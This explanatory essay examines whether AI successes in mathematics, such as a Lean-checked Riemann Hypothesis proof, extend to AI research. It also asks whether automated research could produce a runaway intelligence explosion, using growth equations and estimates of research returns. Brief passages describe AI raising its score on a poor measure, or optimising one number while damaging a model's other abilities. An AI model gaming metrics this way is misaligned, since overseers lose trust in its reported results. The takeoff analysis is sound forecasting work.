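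Alpöge released a proof on 20 November. He had worked on it with Claude for months, repeatedly guiding the approach, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a comparison reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore good evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together, but weaker evidence of what the AI could have done alone.

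The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could check that much by reading, so confidence in the proof depends on software. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which volunteers completed in about a day.

1. They confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement that experts had examined.
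2. Dozens of people ran the code on their own computers and got the same output.
3. Two separate tools compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false one.

The third check matters because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would pass the fourth. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found a similar mismatch between the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and the written proof published with it. The Lean proof could be correct even if the written one contained a mistake.

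The Riemann result came much sooner than people had expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A panel of skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

### Papers, results and understanding

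Such a large speedup in discovery might show up in the number of scientific papers. Cunningham and Rush found that mathematics submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, have risen steeply, though by very different amounts in different subfields. Submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, averaged 368 a month in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. About half of all new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine, and the true share is probably higher.

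A paper is a unit of output and may contain no real discovery. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined about 70,000 papers for signs of progress that a simple count would miss. He found no rise in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper. Researchers who had posted papers before 2020 put their names on more papers each year, but most of the increase came from larger teams. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per researcher was nearly flat.

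Brand also had AI agents review 4,800 proofs for errors. If mathematicians were using AI to check their work, recent proofs should have contained fewer of the errors that an AI can catch. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than before, which suggests that many researchers had not yet adopted the AI tools available to them. His data end mostly in 2025, so we can't use them to determine what happened in 2026. They show that a field can produce more papers without each paper contributing more, and that an increase in papers alone is poor evidence of faster discovery.

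Famous theorems are better evidence, because people had tried and failed to prove them. But even a correct proof may contribute less to a field than mathematicians hoped. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a common view that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding. Until recently it was hard to get either proof or understanding without the other. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three results announced on 20 November by how far people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

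This affects how quickly one discovery leads to another. In a post five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) argued that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would do little for weather forecasting, since engineers already know how well their simulations work, and that much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while solving it. He warned that an AI could answer the question in a form that kept the problem from leading to further advances. The simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are encouraging because people made an AI result easier to build on within days, though doing the same for the Riemann proof may take years.

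### Why some fields and not others

Cunningham and Rush offer four possible explanations for the uneven pattern, each with a different prediction about the fields that have not yet sped up.

The first possible explanation is spending. People have put a great deal of money into finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic alone committed up to $100 million in AI credits to the effort. If money explains the pattern, other fields should speed up once someone funds the work. Matrix multiplication fits this explanation, since the exponent hardly moved for decades and then fell sharply when OpenAI set its AI to work on thousands of problems. But OpenAI's models were also improving, so the effect of the money is hard to isolate. The nanoGPT contest fits less well. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek observed that people had already spent heavily on AI attempts there and achieved little.

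Another possibility is that some fields are harder for AI. Ease of checking may explain part of the difference, because an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. It can't explain all of it, because a chess program's rating and a model's training time are also easy to check, and progress on neither sped up. The number of places to look may matter more. Vulnerabilities can be anywhere in millions of lines of code, much of which nobody has examined closely, whereas an improvement to Stockfish has to be found in a single program that experts have been tuning for more than a decade. The measures also differ, since a trivial flaw adds one to a count of vulnerabilities, while a trivial improvement hardly changes a chess rating.

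Secrecy could also produce the pattern. AI companies have good reason to publicize a proof of a famous theorem and to hide a cheaper way of training models. They have still disclosed some gains. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one of the main operations in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI has credited one of its models with making text generation more than 15% more efficient. Neither gain appears in the seven public series. Anthropic also restricts how much its public models will help with building advanced AI, so outsiders may have weaker tools than the companies do. A flat public record is therefore only weak evidence that progress inside the companies is flat.

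The last explanation is poor data. Where discoveries are hard to date or compare, errors tend to make a real change in slope harder to see. This probably explains some of the uncertainty about mathematics, but not the flat line for Stockfish, which has the best data.

A burst of discoveries can come from an AI that isn't getting any better. Suppose a new tool can find 1,000 of the flaws in existing software, and each year it finds half of those that remain. It finds 500 in the first year, 250 in the second and 125 in the third. The first year alone would look like a dramatic acceleration, even though the tool never changed and the rate of discovery was about to fall. Some of the rise in vulnerabilities may come from working through a backlog like this. OpenAI's October release could be another example, since it published hundreds of results on one day and left over 90% of the problems unsolved.

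To test whether a burst of discoveries is more than a backlog being cleared, researchers can give later models the problems that earlier models failed to solve. If each new model solves a substantial share of the remaining problems, AI's ability to make discoveries is growing. Even then, the growth could come entirely from human researchers and larger computers. A fast takeoff driven by feedback also requires the discoveries themselves to make the next model better.

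## Does skill at mathematics or science carry over to AI research?

AI's most impressive discoveries so far are in mathematics, but the second step of the argument requires AI to be good at AI research too. The two fields are similar in some ways and very different in others, and whether skill carries over depends largely on how easily people can check the results.

### Why cheap checking matters

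Developers now train AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, the computer marks each one right or wrong, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of feedback. Nobody has to show the model a good answer, so it can keep improving on problems that no person can solve.

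Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated on tasks that are harder to check. AI companies also worked especially hard on those two subjects, so ease of checking may not fully explain the acceleration.

Checking also helps when the trained model works on a new problem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of solving it at least once, and a reliable checker will pick out the correct answer. If the checker wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, then on average about three of the 300 answers will be right and six will be wrong but accepted, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. Without a checker, the researcher doesn't know which of the 300 answers are right.

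A proof in Lean comes close to the ideal case, but an ordinary written proof does not. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October mathematics manuscripts a day after publishing them, because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

### Sorting AI research by the cost of a check

Some AI research is as easy to check as a Lean proof, but some is much harder to check than a proof written in ordinary prose. The times in this table are rough.

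| Task | How to check the result | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip | Compare its output with the old version's, and time both | Seconds to minutes |
| Lowering a small model's training loss, a measure of its prediction errors | Train the model and score it on text it has not seen | Minutes to hours |
| Fixing a fault in a training run | Apply the fix and see whether the run recovers | Hours to days |
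| Predicting how a method will behave at large scale | Train a large model with it | Months |
| Choosing a research direction | Pursue it, and compare it with directions nobody took | Years, if ever |

An AI can try thousands of kernels overnight and keep the fastest. No company can train its largest model 300 times to find which three of 300 ideas work, since a single training run can take three months or more. Researchers instead test ideas on small models and extrapolate. According to Chan and colleagues, some extrapolations from very small models already work, but small experiments may be of little use for predicting what happens at the largest scales. If the test is unreliable, an AI that searches through thousands of ideas will find many that pass it but don't work.

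OpenAI researchers' use of AI roughly follows this order. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of its coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, using Epoch AI's catalogue of research work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and agents later took on much more technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of their output. That measure probably understates planning, because deciding to abandon a project takes fewer words than coding the next one. But OpenAI reported that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

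### The case that AI research will follow mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but the speed of progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours.

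Patel responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI systems can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and argues that the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, while AI companies want models that are more capable or cheaper to train, and will use a method that nobody understands. Solving thousands of small, well-defined problems would therefore be worth far more to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

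His main historical example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. Many people already knew about attention, a technique that lets a model use information from distant parts of a text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. On this account, much of AI research is combining known ideas and testing the combinations, which AI has been doing very well in mathematics.

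This example looks easier in hindsight than it was. A researcher in 2015 could have combined attention with many other ideas, and didn't know which combination would work in a model thousands of times larger. Still, an AI that could build and test hundreds of combinations would need less foresight than a person who only had time to test five.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers some of the objections readers raised to the essay. Cindy Wu had argued that most of the work lies in defining a good measure of progress, because an AI will find ways to raise its score on a bad one without becoming more capable. Patel replied that good measures already exist. The most important is loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. Others include how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on writing from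 before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that a method invented for one measure often helps on others. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating images.

Another objection was that progress depends on better data, which might need experts in every subject. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text, than model design did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and generate synthetic text, and AI researchers can do both without knowing much about other subjects. This is evidence for Patel, although the private datasets at AI companies may have improved in other ways.

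Nine days after Patel's essay appeared, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also suggested that "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027 (quoted in overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training it to predict text, so held-out loss is the measure to watch. Part of his reasoning is that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

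Held-out loss is easy to measure, but it has failed to reflect a lot of progress. OpenAI's own figures put GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together on this measure, although almost three years separated them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. An AI told to minimise loss might never have tried either approach. The same article quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, so there is little reason to trust a forecast about the next threshold.

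### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a fast takeoff. He argues that a runaway process would require that AI can keep improving itself, that each improvement leads to a larger one, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it goes. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

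His first source of friction is that the kinds of research that AI can automate are too narrow. He agrees that agents can already lower a model's loss on a test, but a better score often doesn't make the model more useful to the people who work with it. A model that improves at many tasks also may not improve at designing experiments or building its successor.

Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together. After pretraining, developers adjust a model to follow instructions and do particular jobs. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of this stage lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent that optimises one number can easily damage those abilities without detecting it.

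Coding offers some support for this. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which software maintainers reviewed code changes written by AI agents. All the changes had passed the automatic tests in a well-known benchmark, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The automatic tests therefore overstated how much of the code was usable, though a good deal of it was.

Lambert and Patel disagree more about what would follow from current AI than about current AI itself. Lambert also expected a year or more of rapid progress. He wrote in March, before the largest mathematical results, but those results don't refute his main point, because a proof has to pass only one test. His case would be weaker if AI began to improve whole models, which must meet competing demands, and not just single scores.

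### How well AI does at AI research

OpenAI published direct measurements in November in a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimated how often agents finished, without human intervention, the tasks its researchers gave them. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Task | Period | Success without human intervention |
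|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and success on the longer ones nearly tripled. But the researchers chose which tasks to delegate rather than using a fixed test, and they may have become better at choosing tasks that suit the agents. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. It updated its method before November.

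The success rates in the two bands also suggest that longer tasks are less of an obstacle than simple multiplication would predict, at least among the tasks that researchers were willing to delegate. If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, with independent chances of success on each, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply 21% on six-hour tasks, but the agents achieved 35%.

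The last two rows don't fit neatly with the idea that AI does best on tasks whose results are easy to check. Engineers can measure the speed of serving code and test whether its output is correct, yet agents failed at three-quarters of those tasks. Easy checking helps AI learn a task, but serving code may still be hard to write because it has to work with a lot of other software and hardware. Monitoring may also be easier, because an agent can succeed by noticing a problem that it couldn't have fixed.

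According to The Rundown AI, the OpenAI researchers whom the company interviewed saw a similar gap between execution and judgement. They criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are impressions from interviews, but they describe AI contributing to the part of the work that Lambert thought would be hardest for it.

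There is also some evidence about judgement from outside OpenAI. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted more accurately than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas would succeed. Developers can train this skill on thousands of old ideas whose outcomes are known, so they don't have to wait to find out whether new ideas succeed. However, the records are incomplete, because researchers seldom publish their failures and very few ideas have been tried at the largest scale, where a good prediction would save the most money.

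Chan and colleagues also describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Earlier tools could not complete this whole cycle. Workshops usually accept more preliminary work than the main conference, and reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, so this one could pass without making any AI system better. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

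### How a discovery shrinks on its way into a model

Even a discovery that AI developers can use directly may have little effect on the next model. AlphaEvolve sped up one operation in Gemini's training by 23%, but this cut total training time by only 1% because the operation was a small part of training. An operation that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23 of its old time, or about 81%, which saves 19%. If that saving cut the total by 1%, the operation must have taken up about 5% of training time. Even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%.

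The effect is even smaller as a share of the whole development process. Cutting 1% from a three-month training run saves a little under a day. If the company takes nine months to develop a model, including the research before training and the testing after it, that shortens development by about 0.3%. The company could instead use the saved computing time to train the model for longer, but 1% more training would make very little difference to its abilities.

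Small gains can add up, though. Each 1% saving leaves 99% of the previous training time, so 69 in a row would halve it. A person might need years to find that many, while a large team of agents might need weeks, if enough savings are left to find. This is the best reason not to dismiss the AlphaEvolve result as trivial. It was one small improvement, and its importance depends on how many more like it AI can find in a month.

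Some discoveries have no effect on the model. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an asymptotic result, meaning it describes how the number of steps grows as problems get larger. A method with slower growth can still take more steps at every size anyone uses. If one method takes n² steps and another takes 1,000,000 × n, the second is faster only when n is above a million. OpenAI's 3-SAT method becomes faster only on problems far too large for any computer to store.

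A practical 3-SAT method would not speed up training much either, because training consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Developers might benefit indirectly through chip design, but a better chip takes years to reach a data centre.

Another of OpenAI's October results was a faster Fourier transform, an operation that splits a signal into its frequencies and that engineers use constantly. The old method takes about n log n steps for a signal with n samples. The new one lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.999…, with many more nines. For a signal with a billion samples, that saves less than a billionth of the work, even if the new method adds no other work. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do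 new things with them, some of them practical.

### How far the evidence from mathematics goes

Success in mathematics is fairly strong evidence that AI will become very good at the parts of AI research with a quick, reliable score. Developers can use the same training method for both, and an AI that can search patiently through proofs can search through kernels in much the same way. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence that AI will be good at predicting what will work at large scale, and weaker still that it will be good at choosing a research direction. Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson includes a chapter on how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. AI companies find out sooner than that whether a research direction was good, but not soon enough for an AI to learn from thousands of examples.

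OpenAI's success rates on AI research tasks are better evidence of how good AI is at AI research today than any theorem it has proved. They show that agents are useful and improving quickly but still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person a few hours. Progress in mathematics is better evidence of how quickly that could change. In early 2026, a sceptic could fairly say that AI had solved only neglected mathematical problems, but by autumn it had solved one of the most famous. A success rate of 46% is therefore a poor guide to what agents will be able to do a year later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that AI research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

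The second step therefore holds for a growing part of AI research, but not yet all of it. The most persuasive evidence that it holds more widely would be a series of models whose central ideas came from AI and worked in a full-scale training run. Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra may be an early case, but that is only one model, and OpenAI's researchers described the contribution as help.

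## When do discoveries compound, and when do they fade?

The third step of the argument is that advances in AI research compound, so that each one speeds up the search for the next. Better software lets a developer run more AI researchers, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Economists weigh these two effects with a simple equation.

### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation often use this equation, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

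dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. It doubles when developers need half as much compute for the same result. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their speed and ability. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to work with:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work on it. If λ is 1, doubling research labour doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the growth rate by only 41%, because some of the extra researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, unless research labour increases.

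While people do the research, E rises only when companies hire. After full automation, E depends on A. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed to run one artificial researcher. The same computers can then run twice as many, so E is proportional to A, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E gives

growth rate of A = (kA)^λ / A^β = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since k^λ is constant, any change in the growth rate depends on the exponent λ−β. As A rises, software growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and stays at the same percentage rate if they are equal. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β, so automated research speeds up only if r is above 1.

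E = kA holds exactly if better software only reduces the compute needed to run AI. If it makes AI more capable instead, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a given gain in A is equivalent to adding a proportional number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a toy example. One artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the number of researchers that the computers can run, so the first doubling takes two months. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, two researchers take three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers take 4.5 months to write the next 18. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the second doubling takes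 1.5 months and the third takes just over one. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but growth slows only if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last.

### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software progress alone doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. The table shows what happens after a first doubling of that length under two sets of exponents.

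| Doubling of A | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r ≈ 1.4) | λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 10.3 months |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 23.8 months |
| All nine | 17 months | about 9 years |

In the middle column, λ−β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times, since 1.31^8.5 is roughly 10. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is

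4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Like Bostrom's hyperbolic equation, this one reaches infinity in a finite time. Infinitely many doublings would take only about 19 months in total, so growth has to slow within two months of reaching ten times today's pace.

In the right-hand column, λ−β is −0.3. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.3, or 0.81, so each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. After 17 months, software is about eight times better than at the start, compared with roughly 500 times better in the other case.

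Progress that fades can still be fast for a while, because full automation could begin with a sudden increase in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could do 20 million researcher-days of work every day, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. This estimate also assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

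Eth and Davidson therefore consider a first doubling that takes only a month. With r at 0.7, later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this might be similar to the current yearly improvement in the best AI from software and hardware combined. An r below 1 rules out a runaway process but still allows a year of very rapid progress.

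Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last in their example and 23% longer in the table, although r is 0.7 in both. The difference arises because they ignored duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ at 1 and makes β about 1.43. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how sharply depends on the individual values of λ and β.

### Why falling research productivity does not settle the matter

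The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, which is the growth each researcher produces. Productivity was falling in every area they studied. Their most famous figure is the 18-fold rise in chip research that Thorstad used against Bostrom.

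An earlier version, by Bloom and colleagues (2017), shows how widespread the decline is.

| Area | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% |
| Crop seeds | About 5% |
| Treatment of cancer and heart disease | About 5% |
| US economy as a whole | 5.1% |
| Average of individual firms | About 10% |

In the US economy, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, but research effort has risen by a factor of 23, so the growth rate has fallen by less than half.

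This is strong evidence that β is above zero, and that a fixed number of researchers can't keep a field growing at a steady percentage. But it doesn't show whether r is above 1. For that, we need to know how much growth each increase in research effort produced.

If growth is steady, E^λ / A^β stays constant. When E doubles, E^λ and A^β both rise by a factor of 2^λ, so A rises by a factor of 2^(λ/β). Each doubling of research effort therefore goes with r = λ/β doublings of the technology, and researchers can estimate r by dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort.

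Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 6.8%, so r for chips was about 5. That figure counts spending on equipment as well as people. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts r for chip technology at about 3 when counting only human thinking. For the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2.4, which gives an r of about 0.3.

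Research productivity fell at a similar rate in both cases, yet r was far above 1 for chips and far below 1 for the economy. When growth is steady, productivity falls as fast as the number of researchers rises, so a steep fall may simply mean that a field hired quickly.

Bloom and colleagues show why growth driven by human researchers hasn't exploded. Better chips didn't automatically produce more chip engineers, so companies had to find and pay for them. Full automation would remove that limit for AI research, because each improvement in software would also supply more automated researchers.

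### Estimates of r for AI software

Eth and Davidson argue that AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, r is above 1, and replacing the human researchers with AI would make progress accelerate. They start from Epoch AI's estimates of r. The estimate for computer vision, in which AI interprets images, was about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other software were 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for allocating resources), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

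These figures measure efficiency, meaning the same performance from less compute or data. They leave out much of the progress from new abilities and from the later stages of training. Adding rough allowances for both, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if compute stops growing, a range in which discoveries could either compound or fade.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated λ and β for three areas of AI, using Bayesian statistics to find the values that best fitted the data. They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year, as counted in OpenAlex, a public database. For output, they used existing estimates of how quickly software in each area had become more efficient.

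Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by the staff and compute OpenAI used from 2022 to 2025. Software improved by about 1.6 doublings a year, while compute grew by about 1.9 and staff by about 1.2. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it took about two-thirds of research spending. Combined effort therefore doubled about 1.7 times a year, which gives an r of about 0.96. Switching between counting papers and counting one company's staff and compute is enough to move r across the threshold.

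*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that software efficiency, AI companies' staff and their compute have each roughly tripled every year, which also puts r at about 1, the threshold. The paper also lists an estimate that software has improved tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, which would make r about 2.1.

### How far to trust these estimates

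Paper counts are a crude measure of research labour because many of the people who train models at AI companies publish little, and because ideas often move between fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which help information pass through a network with many layers. That idea owes a great deal to computer vision researchers, whom a count of language papers leaves out.

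Ho and Whitfill suspect that this kind of omission makes their company-based estimate too low. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so a measure of effort that included both would grow more slowly, and each doubling of effort would correspond to more software progress. But a broad count would also include many papers that contributed nothing to language models, and nobody knows exactly which research to count.

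A more serious problem is that compute was growing rapidly throughout the period. Researchers usually estimate software progress as whatever improvement the growth in compute can't explain. That works only if an algorithm is equally useful at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues show how it can fail with an extreme example, in which

ability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is the compute used for training. Suppose A and T both start at 1 and rise to 10. Ability rises from 1 to 100. A researcher who divides that by the tenfold rise in compute will credit algorithms with the other factor of ten. But if compute had stayed at 1, the same better algorithms would have left ability at 1. All of the apparent software progress depended on having more compute.

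Real algorithms aren't that extreme, but some also help more at larger scale. The transformer improves large models a lot and small models relatively little. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If AI companies automated their research while their compute stayed fixed, r could be considerably lower than estimates based on historical data.

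The estimates of λ are also hard to believe. Chan and colleagues got the 1.40 in the first worked case by averaging Ho and Whitfill's three central values. With a λ of 1.40, a company that doubled its researchers overnight would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume λ is below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They had only one average growth rate for each area, so many pairs of λ and β with the same ratio fit the data about equally well. They hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

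Even if the estimate of r is right, the timing depends heavily on λ. Suppose r is about 1.39, as in the first worked case, but λ is 0.6, which makes β about 0.43. Each doubling then takes 89% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 37 months. To reach that speed, software has to improve nearly a million-fold, compared with less than 400-fold in the original case. The 17-month figure is therefore much less secure than the claim that r is above 1, which is itself uncertain.

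Other errors push the estimates up or down by unknown amounts. Most of the estimates leave out later stages of training, which probably makes r too low. They also count a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary researchers, although even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a brilliant one. The equation itself pushes the estimates the other way. Economists have tested it mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, and it allows a large enough workforce to make any amount of progress in five minutes, which is impossible if researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

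The evidence doesn't establish that r is above 1, but it puts r close enough to 1 that we can't rule this out. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate about a 50% chance that software progress alone would accelerate, ignoring any human decision to slow it down. Their estimate rises to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if robots build the chip factories too, though both routes involve slow physical work.

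### Does today's AI already sustain its own progress?

The condition r > 1 applies after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues worked out a similar condition for AI that does only part of the research. It is met if a more capable model adds enough to research effort to produce an equally large improvement in the next model, without more people or compute.

The measure of capability here is an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. Past data suggest that doubling software quality raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is about 1, research effort also has to double over those 4.5 points to keep progress from slowing, so each point has to add roughly 15% to research effort.

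Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from around that time found no clear benefit from using AI for programming. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, so the real figure may be even lower.

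However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So AI may cross the threshold before full automation, even though it probably hadn't during the period measured.

### How far could acceleration go?

World population growth accelerated for centuries and then slowed, and Thorstad uses it as an example of hyperbolic growth that broke down. By Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, because more people produced more food and more ideas for farming. The population has not doubled since 2000. Any period of accelerating growth is only one part of an S-shaped curve, so the size of an intelligence explosion depends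 on how much growth is possible before the curve flattens.

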